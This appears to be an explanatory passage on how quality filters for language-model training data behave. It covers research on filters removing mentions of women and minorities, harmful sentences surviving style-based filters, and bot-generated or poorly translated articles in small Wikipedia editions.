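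Stricter filtering isn't always better. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Gao trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of web text, filtered at six levels of strictness (α from 1 to 8). Gururangan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that aggressive filtering makes models worse at downstream tasks.

"Better" in these studies mostly means better at standard tests. Deas and colleagues point out that those tests use material such as exam questions and video captions, which contain little African American Language, so a filter could remove all of it from the training data without lowering the score. Testing this way is also somewhat circular, because many of the questions on several well-known tests came from Wikipedia. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) notes that models trained on the 745 gigabytes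 of C4 only slightly outperformed models trained on 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia on those tests.

### Whether filtering removes abuse

The evidence suggests that keeping pages that resemble an encyclopedia is not a good way to get rid of abuse. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to samples of about 100,000 web pages from 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed, sorting the people by sex and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows four of the filters.

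| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Resemblance to popular web pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed women more often than men. Among Western women, the occupation they removed most was pornographic actor, so part of the difference comes from deleting pornography, as intended. The two filters based on resemblance removed men more often, even though Wikipedia has far more biographies of men. A classifier that learns which words are typical of Wikipedia doesn't necessarily select pages about the same people.

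The filter based on Wikipedia kept 85 percent of all sentences and more than 90 percent of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had marked as harmful. Harmful sentences therefore made up a slightly larger share of the text after filtering. The filter based on popular web pages kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69 percent of the harmful ones, so the harmful share rose by about a quarter.

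The labels are crude, since one of the word lists often matched the phrase "married to". The study also counted only people with an entry in Wikidata, a database run by the same organisation as Wikipedia. But its result agrees with an earlier finding that Tatariya and colleagues attribute to Longpre and colleagues, that careful filtering for quality can make a model both more capable and more likely to write toxic text. Newspapers and encyclopedias discuss crime, war and racism in well-formed sentences, which a filter for style tends to keep. To reduce abuse, a developer needs a filter that targets it, but that filter may also delete harmless text by or about minorities.

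### Small Wikipedias as a yardstick

All of this assumes that the Wikipedia articles are well written, which is usually true in English. Tatariya and colleagues checked every non-English edition with cleaning methods that developers normally use only on web crawls. The methods delete characters from the wrong writing system and exact or near copies of articles, and they removed 29 percent of the articles and 12 percent of the text.

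Almost all of the deleted articles were near copies. Many came from bots, programs that create thousands of articles by filling a template with names and numbers. The table lists some of the editions that lost the most to this step.

| Edition | Articles | Removed as near copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cebuano (Philippines) | 6.1 million | 80% |
| Vietnamese | 1.3 million | 58% |
| Swedish | 2.6 million | 47% |
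| Dutch | 2.1 million | 35% |

Most of these are large editions, and article count is a poor guide to quality. By an earlier estimate, bots wrote 99 percent of the Cebuano articles. Removing exact copies cut the Yorùbá edition's 33,819 articles by nearly 60 percent, and many of the copies contained only the word for "reference". But 113 editions in languages with very little digital text were in the best of the four quality groups, which suggests that a few dedicated editors can keep a small edition in good condition.

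To test whether the deleted text was useful, the researchers trained small models on Wikipedia editions in 50 languages, before and after cleaning, and measured how well the models recognised a text's topic. Most results changed by less than 5 points. The Cebuano model improved by 12 percent. The model for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, got worse by a similar amount, probably because cleaning had removed more than half of its 13,000 articles. Deleting the same number of articles at random usually did more damage, so most of the deleted text was of little use.

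Cleaning doesn't detect bad translation, which may be the worse problem. Wikipedia offers its editors machine translation tools, which people can use to produce articles in languages they don't speak well. In the Assamese edition, Tatariya and colleagues found an article about Alexander Fleming that was mostly copied from the English one. They could detect it because Assamese and English use different scripts. The method would miss English text in an edition that uses the Latin alphabet, and poor translations in any script.

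Tatariya and colleagues cite several such cases from earlier research. A 2020 study found that non-native speakers had apparently written much of the Yorùbá and Twi editions, leaving out accent marks that readers need. A 2024 study found that speakers of Creole languages often could not understand sentences from the Wikipedias in their languages. Tatariya and colleagues also cite Judah's 2025 account of the translation problem, and they doubt that anyone can solve it without human readers.

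Errors in a small Wikipedia edition can spread to other training text. Developers used Wikipedia to train the program that sorts Common Crawl by language for CCNet, a widely used method of preparing web text. If the articles in a language are mostly templates and faulty translations, a program trained on them may accept web pages with the same faults and reject pages written by speakers of the language. A quality filter that uses the same articles as positive examples would repeat the mistake. For many languages with small editions, Wikipedia is one of the few public collections of text, so developers have little else to check the results against.
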